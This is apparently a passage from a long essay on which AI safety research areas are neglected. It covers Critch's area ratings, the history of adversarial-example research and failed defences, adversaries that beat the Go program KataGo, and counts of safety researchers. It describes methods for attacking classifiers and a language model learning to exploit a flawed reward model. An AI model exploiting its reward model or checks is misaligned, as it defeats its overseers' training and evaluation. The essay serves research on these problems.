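Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the discount should be much larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people working on something else won't help much with its core problems. He estimated that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the invented inputs above, the academics' 30% would equal the work of about 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of about 91%.

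Shlegeris also thought that two results from the dedicated field in 2019 alone were more significant than any of the nine academic contributions Leech had listed from two decades. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across. He said that measuring value would be clearly better than counting heads, and asked whether anyone had reviewed past contributions that way. Shlegeris's 70% was also an impression, so neither of them had measured the value they disagreed about. Leech later judged that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

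Another commenter agreed that existing academic work made AI safety less neglected, but wasn't sure that this mattered. This commenter's own argument that outsiders would do some of the work was about the future. The division-of-labour argument also depends on what outsiders will do, which Leech's headcount can't establish. Leech did expect academia's contribution to grow, perhaps until it dwarfed the dedicated field's, because younger academics were more sympathetic and commercial incentives would strengthen as AI became more capable. Someone else in the discussion expected indirect help to become less efficient, because AI research branches out as it grows and a smaller proportion of it would be close to alignment unless alignment became one of the field's own goals.

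Theory could remain neglected even as academic safety work grew. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* observed that it is hard to publish in a serious AI venue without either showing that something works or using theory to explain a phenomenon people have already seen. MIRI's theory of ideal agents did neither. This supports the forecast that academics would not work on such theory, although it doesn't show that the theory was worth doing.

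Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made a different objection, that almost every cause gets indirect help. Much biomedical research, for example, helps prevent ageing. If every cause gets the same proportion of outside help, counting that help doesn't change their ranking. 80,000 Hours usually counted only direct effort under neglectedness and accounted for indirect effort under solvability, since extra direct effort solves a smaller share of a problem when outsiders already do most of the useful work. Counting indirect effort under both would penalise a cause twice.

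Leech accepted the point about ranking causes, but thought that safety researchers still needed to know the absolute amount of help. He wrote that they had to ask, "is a giant wave of thousands of smart people going to come?" The answer could easily affect which part of AI safety somebody should choose, though it might not affect whether they should work on AI safety rather than ageing.

The total can also look adequate while an essential part gets no attention. One commenter pointed out that this does little harm when another part can substitute for it, but that researchers probably need to solve both alignment and robustness. Formal verification shows how indirect work can stall for this reason. MIRI had left it to an active outside community, but a commenter on Leech's post argued that proofs about a program are of little use until somebody can state exactly what the program should do.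 Nobody had a formal specification of "doesn't manipulate us", and thousands more verification experts would not have produced one unless some of them worked on that question.

Leech's model left out industry, where a later commenter thought much of the practical work was happening. The commenter was bringing AI models into hospital radiology clinics, where unfamiliar images were such a problem that the team had to build more models to check that each scan showed the right body part the right way round. Every large company deploying machine learning had a similar incentive to make it robust. The commenter therefore found it perverse that safety researchers were moving from agent foundations towards prosaic alignment just as commercial and academic interest in practical problems was growing rapidly. But the commenter made an exception for research into how networks work at the level of individual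 neurons and connections. Explaining AI had become a popular subject, but the commenter estimated that more than 90% of the work did very little to reveal how models worked.

### Critch scores the fields one by one

A count of everyone who contributes to AI safety doesn't show which parts of it are short of help. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated ten areas. He had been on MIRI's machine learning team in 2016 and had since moved to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. He scored each area out of ten for how much contributions to it would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, and for how neglected it was in 2015, how neglected it was in 2020 and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He also scored how much a researcher would learn about these risks by studying the area.

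| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch defined neglect by how much technical progress an area had made compared with how much he thought it needed. A crowded area can therefore score highly on neglect if its researchers have achieved little. He found research on how people interact with robots especially hard to score. He would have given it 3 for 2020 based on its size, but he gave it 4 because he wanted the whole of AI to move in that direction, and the area was still very small compared with that hope. These scores can't simply go into 80,000 Hours' formula, because they already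 include a judgement about how much work an area deserves.

His scores for robustness and agent foundations closely match the division-of-labour forecast. He thought robustness had never been especially neglected in the history of automation and never would be, because technology companies can't release products without it, though reinforcement learning was a partial exception. He guessed that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, which had a small staff. Academic work on the subject had hardly grown in five years, and he didn't expect it to grow much by default. He wrote the 2015 scores with hindsight and called all his scores entirely subjective, so they show what a well-placed researcher believed in 2020 but can't confirm that earlier forecasts were right.

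Critch gave agent foundations the highest neglect score of the ten areas at every date, but only 3 for helpfulness. He valued it mainly as education, because it questioned assumptions that other safety researchers took for granted, and his score of 8 for educational value was also the highest. If people delegate a task to an AI system a million times, and any single case could end in disaster, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each case to be just 55% sure that all of them will go safely. This is a good reason to examine the basic ideas carefully. But a better understanding of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate people, or help someone build a powerful system hostile to human survival. Critch recommended applying the theory to subjects such as fairness and accountability.

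We can roughly compare the areas by multiplying each one's helpfulness score by its neglect score for 2020, though Critch did not do this himself. The results are 3 for robustness, 24 for agent foundations, 48 for interpretability and 56 for accountability. Agent foundations, the theoretical area, scores much higher than robustness, as we would expect from the division-of-labour argument, but interpretability and accountability score higher still, even though they were less neglected.

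Paul Christiano disputed the low score for robustness. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research on robustness mostly brings the release forward. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. For example, if reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by one point a year, a company that waits for 5 points of reliability releases after 5 years. If research makes reliability improve by 1.5 points a year instead, the company releases after 3 years and 4 months, and the product is no more reliable. But if the company waits for a combined 10 points, the same research moves the release from 5 years to 4 and raises reliability at release from 5 points to 6.

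Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor. On his view, companies would do robustness work anyway and extra research would hardly make their products safer, whereas on Christiano's view extra research could still be worth doing even though companies had their own reasons to pay for it.

Neglect also came up when Christiano questioned Critch's emphasis on how AI systems affect society as a whole. Another commenter asked why anyone should put all their hopes on aligning individual systems when work on these broader effects was relatively neglected. Christiano said he wasn't proposing that, but was asking why Critch considered the broader work so much more important even before accounting for neglect.

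### Neglected problems inside machine learning

Two years later, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated research areas again in their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They considered only problems that suited machine learning experiments and that researchers could study without making AI much more capable. In the fifth post, they gave each area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability.

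Adversarial robustness received one dot for neglectedness because many researchers were studying it. Detecting unusual inputs received two. Its most cited paper had just over 1,000 citations, compared with over 10,000 for a leading paper on adversarial robustness. Honest AI received three dots. So did making systems averse to gaining more power than they need, which only a handful of people were working on, and building AI that could do original moral philosophy, which nobody was working on.

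The division-of-labour forecast held for some practical problems but not others. Even within adversarial robustness, it held only in part. Academics rarely studied the largest systems because they lacked the computing power, and few researchers had considered attackers with large budgets and methods that nobody had specified in advance. An experimenter in 2022 could therefore be working on a problem as neglected as any theorist's.

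The ratings also depend on how neglect is defined. Hendrycks and Woodside gave transparency one dot for neglectedness because it had a large community and plenty of funding, including tens of millions of dollars from the American defence research agency DARPA. They also gave it only one dot for tractability, since it had repeatedly failed to meet its own goals, such as finding behaviour that another person had hidden in a network. In 2020, Critch had scored the neglect of interpretability, much the same subject, at 6 out of 10, under a definition that counts a well-funded field as neglected if the funding has produced little.

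The ratings didn't cover agent foundations, but an earlier post in the series by Hendrycks and Woodside gave a reason to doubt mathematical theory in general, arguing that it had rarely driven progress in deep learning. In the 1980s, many very able researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry and probabilistic models. They didn't solve it, and the field later advanced through large collections of images, more computing power and neural networks. Improvements in deep learning mostly came from trying many things and keeping what worked. Researchers still couldn't explain why some of the most useful ones helped, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network.

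Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that new methods periodically make most earlier techniques obsolete. Somebody who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a method that was still useful in 2022, but could have built a lasting dataset or trained people who became professors. Toby Ord had similarly favoured building up the field over early research on particular risks. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that researchers who are good at mathematics have an incentive to believe that theory matters, and that those who struggle with deep learning have an incentive to expect something else to replace it. A group of logicians might have a comparative advantage in theory, and that same advantage could make them poor judges of whether theory is needed.

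Morgan Rogers objected that the history of capabilities was the wrong evidence. Woodside replied that usable theory would give firmer guarantees than trial and error, but he doubted that anyone would produce it for safety, because deep learning had no such theory. He granted that someone who thought engineering could never make AI safe should work on theory despite its poor record, but he didn't share that view of engineering.

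Rogers answered that theory had shaped machine learning systems for decades, and had lost its place because automated learning performed better. If performance is not the only aim, theory might still work, with some loss of capability. Privacy rules cause a similar loss, since systems could learn from more data without them. Rogers added that theorists had predicted failures that later appeared in real systems, and mentioned attacks on image classifiers, but didn't describe a particular case. Computer vision gives some support for separating performance from other aims, because people could see that a classifier was labelling more photographs correctly without understanding why it worked. A developer who wants assurance about untested situations can't rely on a score in the same way.

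Rogers raised the argument from neglect only at the end, saying that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering and that safety would benefit if some of them applied their experience to theory. Woodside could have agreed that many people were already doing engineering and still rejected the suggestion, because he doubted that the extra theorists would produce anything usable.

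## 2013 to 2026: what academia did with robustness

The division-of-labour argument includes the testable forecast that other researchers would take care of robustness without help from the safety field. Other researchers did write thousands of papers on the problem, but Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google DeepMind who has spent years testing their work, was gloomy about the results. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he offered his field to alignment researchers as a "cautionary tale".

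### From one paper to more than 13,000

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched by computer for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the difference. The network labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich".

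Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a network still got 51% right. It got every adversarial digit wrong, although those had been changed much less.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,000 pixel values by +1 or −1, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Someone who knows the signs can lower the total by 90 by shifting each pixel by 0.03 in the right direction. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 2. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that simple linear classifiers like this one have the same weakness as deep networks.

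Carlini kept a list of papers on the subject. Carlini (2018), a reading guide he last updated in November 2019, puts the total at over 1,000. By the time of the talk it was almost 10,000, and according to Waseda University's *New pages* it had reached 13,697 when he stopped updating the list in September 2025. A group at Waseda University in Japan has continued the list with software trained on Carlini's choices. The software had selected another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. This later count is less strict, because nobody checks each paper by hand and the software also includes papers on related subjects, such as tampering with training data.

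The forecast about effort was therefore right. If the 110 or so researchers in the dedicated safety field had written a hundred papers on adversarial examples, Carlini's list would have been less than 1% longer. Not everyone who did the work was an academic, though. The first paper came from researchers at Google and Facebook as well as New York University and the University of Montreal, and Carlini works for a company.

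### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem into one formula. They wanted to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the set of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The loss, L, measures how wrong the network's answer is. An attacker adds a change δ to the picture, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the defender chooses θ to keep this worst-case loss low on average.

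Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and training it. The attack starts with a random change to the picture, within a set limit. It then computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, moves the pixels slightly that way, and pulls back any that have passed the limit. After several such steps, the network trains on the altered picture with its correct label. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

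If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. Nobody can check every change, but Mądry and colleagues found signs that their search came close to the worst case. For each of a few images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The changes it found differed, but they raised the loss by almost the same amount. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using the same kind of information would do much better.

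Researchers usually compare defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In the standard test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues' network got 46% of the pictures right under their own strongest attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested the network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has since become the usual test, and found that it got 44.04% right. The best network in that paper, from 2019, scored 59.53%. The highest score in the records that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used is 75.28%.

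In 2013, attackers had succeeded on every picture, so this is a real improvement. But progress slowed after 2019. The record rose by about 15 points between 2017 and 2019, then by about 16 more over the next five years. Carlini recalled that the trend had made him optimistic in 2020, because it pointed to something like 90% by 2024. He said that progress had "plateaued" instead, which slightly overstates the slowdown, since the record was still rising by about three points a year. But the best network still fails on a quarter of the pictures, in a task that Carlini said any five-year-old can do.

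Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether bigger networks and more data would be enough to make networks robust. They trained networks of many sizes, measured how robustness grew and extrapolated. Their best network scored 74%, a record at the time, after training on 300 million artificial pictures. They estimated that matching people would take roughly a billion times as much computing as that network had used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. The extrapolated curve levelled off near 90% however much computing was added. People also scored about 90% in a small experiment, because about a tenth of the altered pictures no longer looked like what their labels said.

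Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The one with the record score labels 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the best ordinary network labels 99.5% correctly, so the robust one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Bunzel found that 98 robust networks scored on average 12 percentage points below the best ordinary network, and about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Papers on robustness seldom report this comparison. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a loss of 2 points as a kind of insurance, but that a loss of 10 could make a system unusable.

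Critch and Christiano disagree about how much weight companies give to reliability, and Christiano's picture of a trade-off fits the case of deliberate attacks better. Unreliability on ordinary inputs drives customers away. But if protection against a deliberate attack makes the product worse for everyone who isn't attacking it, a company has a reason to do without, at least until attacks start to cost it money.

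### Defences that did not work

The scores above come from defences that survived independent testing, which many others did not. Croce and Hein retested 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. In the worst case, accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Several defences that had claimed to beat the record were weaker than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which lost only 3 points when retested.

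Most of the failures had a similar cause. An attacker usually finds adversarial examples by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the network more wrong. Some defences make the gradient useless, often by accident. The standard attack then fails, so the defence looks strong, but the adversarial examples still exist and a slightly different search finds them.

Carlini demonstrated this in the talk with a defence that a leading computer security conference had accepted that year. It labelled 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When Carlini ran its authors' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. This was suspicious, because an attack is meant to cause mistakes. He reasoned that stepping in the opposite direction should lower accuracy. He changed one character in the code to reverse the step, and accuracy fell to 5%.

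*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives the longer history of this defence, called Sabre. After Carlini broke the first version, its developers changed the code, and this happened twice more. Each time, he needed to alter only about one line. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% for the first three versions and 4% for the fourth, compared with 10% for random guessing. One version contained a rounding step whose gradient pointed directly away from the adversarial examples.

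Careful reviewers could have spotted the problem without running any code. The paper reported about 93% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey. Carlini gave GPT-4 an image from the paper and a published checklist for testing defences, and it identified this problem.

The bad paper was part of an older pattern. In early 2020 Carlini and three colleagues spent two months on thirteen recent defences and broke all of them. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports some progress, since ten of the thirteen papers at least included an attempt to design attacks against their own defence. But the defences failed in much the same way as those of two years before, even though the papers argued at length that they had avoided that mistake.

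Carlini gave three reasons. Testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people without security training. The three main machine learning conferences each received 50 to 100 defences at a time, too many for the few qualified reviewers. Somebody who has spent six months building a defence has no incentive to break it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. He also complained that reviewers rejected papers about defences for limited situations and preferred sweeping claims, which were almost always false.

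These problems come from how academics earn publications, and more researchers would not have solved them. Safety researchers who left robustness to academia were relying on academics to respond to the right incentives, and the number of papers doesn't show whether they did. Carlini's experience also suggests that a few outsiders might have made a difference by testing other people's defences, which few researchers did even though many worked on robustness. The handful who did changed what the whole field believed, whereas one more proposed defence would have added almost nothing. Just two researchers, Croce and Hein, developed the test that became the standard.

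### Small changes to small pictures

Even a complete solution to the CIFAR-10 problem might have done little for safety. Carlini's example was a picture of a cat that a network labels "guacamole" after a change nobody can see. He said this doesn't matter in itself, since no one is going to turn cats into guacamole.

Real attackers seldom need such subtle changes. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* examines some of the dangers researchers had cited to justify their work. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can hang a fake tree branch in front of the sign, and a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can smear mud on the number plate. The review quotes researchers who had looked for a compelling case in which the attacker needed an undetectable change and had found none.

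The great advantage of such changes for researchers is that they are easy to measure. A limit of 8 steps per colour value gives every laboratory the same rules, a computer can carry out the attack, and the result is a single score. Mądry and colleagues knew that the limit only roughly captured what looks the same to a person, and they called better measures an important subject for future research. Most of the field kept the limit, although Bartoldson and colleagues eventually showed that attacks within it produce some pictures whose labels are wrong.

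The best reply is that adversarial images matter because they show that a classifier may not have learned the concept it was meant to learn. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had suggested in 2014 that accurate classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on what adversarial examples mean for alignment, takes the same view. People who think they have taught a machine to recognise birds should worry if it has learned a strangely shaped category that includes many things that aren't birds, even if they don't expect an attacker.

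The essay describes two experiments that support this. In one, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on altered pictures. In effect, they altered pictures of birds until an earlier network classified them as bicycles, then labelled them "bicycle", and did the reverse for bicycles. Every label would have looked wrong to a person, but the new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. So the alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell birds from bicycles but that people don't notice or use.

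Justin Gilmer and colleagues used points on two spheres instead of pictures. One sphere was inside the other, in a space with many dimensions, and they trained a network on a million points to classify which sphere each belonged to. The network then made no mistakes in 10 million tests. But the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions, so it would assign some points on each sphere to the other. Soares's radio circuit example had shown that tests can miss a flaw like this, but here the problem was so simple that the researchers could work out exactly where the network was wrong.

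Carlini added a practical reason to study attackers, which is that an attack is a good way to estimate the worst case. If someone trying to make a system fail in a particular way can't do it, the system is unlikely to fail that way by chance. This applies to deception by a language model as much as to image classification.

Adversarial training seems to have not only improved scores but also made networks respond to images more like people do. When Mądry and colleagues searched for changes that would fool their robust network for handwritten digits, the successful ones looked meaningful, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues later found that changes designed to fool robust networks also fooled people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats this similarity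 to human perception as a sign that the problem may have a solution.

A commenter on the essay doubted that adversarial training would carry over to alignment. The method requires a list of the changes an attacker may make, and it assumes that a slightly altered picture keeps its label. If the attacker is a powerful AI looking for the situation that scores best by some learned measure of human values, it can consider any situation, and there may be nobody who can reliably supply the correct label. The research on pictures therefore identified a weakness that matters for safety, but mostly developed remedies for a much less important version of it.

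### Would greater capability have been enough?

Safety researchers may have left robustness alone for a reason unrelated to academia. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI writes that they had often expected the problem to solve itself as AI became more capable and general. FAR.AI disputed this. Its only comment on academia was that robustness was a crowded area with modest progress.

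The assumption that academics will solve robustness is easy to confuse with the assumption that greater capability will solve it, because both allow a safety researcher to work on something else. The first depends on how many academics work on robustness, what they publish and whether their defences work. None of this matters to the second, which implies that academic work on robustness is unnecessary too. Somebody who believed the second could therefore prefer theory to robustness without any division of labour. Either assumption can be false while the other is true, so the disappointing record on CIFAR-10 is evidence mainly against the first.

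Evidence against the second came from the board game Go, where superhuman skill should have brought robustness if it did so anywhere. FAR.AI's researchers expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because the programs are built to beat opponents and the strongest ones search through many possible continuations before each move, which should expose a bad plan.

Tony Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program built solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. An earlier adversary had won 99% of its games when KataGo played without searching, but lost once KataGo examined just 32 positions per move. The later adversary still won 76% of its games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than the 2,048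 at which KataGo is already much better than any human.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won about 3% of its games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which is a higher rate than human professionals manage. A Go player on the team then learned the strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, could often beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. Researchers at DeepMind separately found ways to exploit their own copy of AlphaZero, the program whose method the others follow.

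Hardening KataGo made attacks take more training but didn't prevent them. An adversary that began by playing at random learned to beat the original program decisively in as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Against a hardened version, it still needed only 6%.

FAR.AI admitted that Go might be a special case. KataGo was known to struggle with positions that require careful counting, so perhaps the adversary had only found a gap in its ability that a more general system would not have. Greater capability does help somewhat, as larger image networks and those trained on more data tend to be more robust. But language models were the most general systems of the time, and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2022) had found that one remained exploitable even after extensive adversarial training. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transformed society, a 45%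 chance that it would be solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. FAR.AI counted robustness as solved if attackers could not cause a catastrophe, even if systems still made many small mistakes.

A theorist could also expect that neither academics nor greater capability would solve the problem. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes Yudkowsky's 2018 comments on Christiano's research plans. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep the "weird squiggles" that adversarial examples reveal, and he did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. He doubted that Ian Goodfellow, one of the best-known researchers on adversarial examples, would have a competitive method without the squiggles by the time somebody tried to build general AI with machine learning. He still wished Goodfellow well, and said he would recommend giving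 him $1 billion if Goodfellow thought he could use it productively.

Christiano thought that a network needs more capacity to label every slightly altered picture correctly than to label most ordinary pictures correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. Later results showed, as he expected, that robust networks need to be larger and that robustness grows with size and data. But if Bartoldson and colleagues' extrapolation is right, closing the gap on even one small benchmark by adding computing power alone would take a hopelessly large amount of it, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

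Yudkowsky, MIRI's chief theorist, was thus glad that other people were working on robustness but expected them to fail. He could have left the work to them because they were better at it, but not because they were sure to finish it. His reason for working elsewhere was closer to a judgement that machine learning was the wrong foundation, as was Soares's reason for refusing to pursue robustness scores that same year.

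### Robustness for the systems that check other systems

FAR.AI worried more about the AI systems used to train and check a powerful AI than about outsiders tricking the powerful AI itself. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that stands in for a human judge and scores the language model's answers. The language model learns to produce whatever scores well. If it can find mistakes in the reward model, training will push it to exploit them, even though nobody intended an attack. Reward models were already known to give high scores to gibberish, and developers had to penalise the language model for drifting too far from ordinary text.

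FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation as high for methods like this one and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. It rated the risk lower for tools that only inspect a finished system, because they don't train the system and so give it less opportunity to learn how to fool them. On this view, robustness complements alignment, because flaws in the reward model can defeat even a perfect account of what the AI should want.

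Carlini expected defences for language models to be harder to judge than defences for images. He said he could find out within two days whether a new image defence worked, because he knew exactly what counted as a mistake and could use gradient descent to look for one. For language models, nobody had a formula that gives 1 when an answer contains dangerous instructions and 0 when it doesn't. Gradient descent also works badly on text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Carlini granted that text offers an attacker far fewer possibilities than a picture with a million adjustable values, so a defence might be easier to build, but he worried that people would not be able to tell whether it worked.

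Researchers have moved on to these systems anyway. The 226 papers that Waseda University's software picked out for August 2026 include dozens on language models and the agents and robots they control, alongside many on the older image problems. The newer work is closer to what safety researchers need, and again others did most of it. It is unclear whether the new defences will survive independent tests any better than the old ones, and the incentives that Carlini described in 2020 apply to them too.

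FAR.AI based its 2023 advice partly on neglect. Because so many people were already working on robustness, it suggested that safety researchers concentrate on what others had passed over, such as attacks that can change an input in any way, or attacks on highly capable systems. It was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work if some of the networks involved were vulnerable, which it called highly neglected. One proposal was to periodically return the main system to an earlier stage of its training and retrain it under the latest version of its overseer, so that the overseer would only have to avoid being exploited in the same way twice. Carlini, a robustness researcher, similarly told alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

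## 2023 to 2026: empirical safety work grows and theory becomes scarce again

While outsiders wrote thousands of papers on robustness, the dedicated safety field also grew, mostly through experiments on real AI systems. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100.

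### Eight theorists in a field of six hundred

McAleese listed safety organisations, estimated the staff of each and assigned each to one area. The estimates for the groups still active in 2025 add up as follows:

| Area | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly empirical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of AI systems | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
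| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | 52 | 9% |

Of the eight people in agent foundations, five worked at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. Four more people did other theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center. McAleese put MIRI's theory team, which closed in 2024, at ten people, more than the three remaining agent foundations groups combined.

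These figures are rough, because McAleese made intuitive guesses after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Each organisation also has only one label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, whatever they work on. One commenter noticed that each revision of the count had added people who had already been in the field for years, and asked whether the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. The list also leaves out most theorists who work alone. But even 40 people in agent foundations would make up only about 6% of the field.

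McAleese found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. At that rate there would be about 730 by September 2026.

One new researcher would enlarge agent foundations by 12.5% and interpretability by 0.8%. If the two areas were equally important and tractable, and returns were logarithmic, a researcher who joined agent foundations would do about 15 times as much good as one who joined interpretability. Critics of agent foundations doubt its importance, its tractability or both.

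### Safety work inside the companies

McAleese lists 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which is probably too few because the list leaves out employees who work on safety only part of the time. A commenter thought DeepMind had more than 40, not the 30 listed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that include the level of risk they would consider intolerable, according to a MIRI newsletter (2024).

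Companies can reverse such investments quickly. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to solve the alignment problem within four years. It disbanded the team the next year, after both team leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of general AI had left by August 2024.

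Some of what the companies did in the name of safety also made their products better. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give the answers people prefer. Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving all worked on it as part of their alignment research. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in the series *What just happened?* (2026) that this engineering differed very little from what somebody interested only in capabilities would have done. He points out that OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

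If Ngo is right, companies had ample commercial reason to develop the method, and the safety researchers who worked on it were easy to replace. That fits the division-of-labour forecast better than the record on robustness does. Christiano disputes how much the method contributed to ChatGPT and thinks training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

### MIRI gives up on its own theory

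In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, an objective it stated as "Shut it Down" in its communications strategy.

MIRI gave two reasons. The first was that it had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. According to Soares, the engineering-heavy programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. Some of its staff then found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. In a poll in late 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until general AI. The second reason was that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. At a Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, the majority leader opened by asking the guests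 how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

MIRI no longer expected its theoretical work to produce much before it was needed, but it did not say that other people had taken the work over. Theory was as neglected as ever, so in the three-factor framework, neglectedness stayed high while tractability fell. The lack of time also undermines Yudkowsky's serial argument for theory.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that MIRI could help with communication in the short term, but thought research was its "greater comparative advantage" over a longer period. She wanted MIRI to draw on agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and to hire more empirical researchers.

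The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set it up, had grown increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, before deciding to part ways. One commenter on MIRI's announcement wondered how the researchers were "going to eat". The commenter also argued that the point of pausing AI is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring research on the problems that people would need that time to solve.

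One of them, Abram Demski, was still looking for money in August. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for regular donations. He planned to keep studying when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties, a question that includes the Löbian obstacle. He also wanted to publish more, because years of secrecy at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research.

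MIRI itself was not short of money. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, similar to other recent years (MIRI, 2025). About seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky, worked on communication, and a separate team worked on governance. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research.

### Wentworth's streetlight

In 2015, MIRI argued that academia and industry were neglecting its problems. John Wentworth, a researcher who favours theory, made a similar argument about the safety field itself in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared most safety researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

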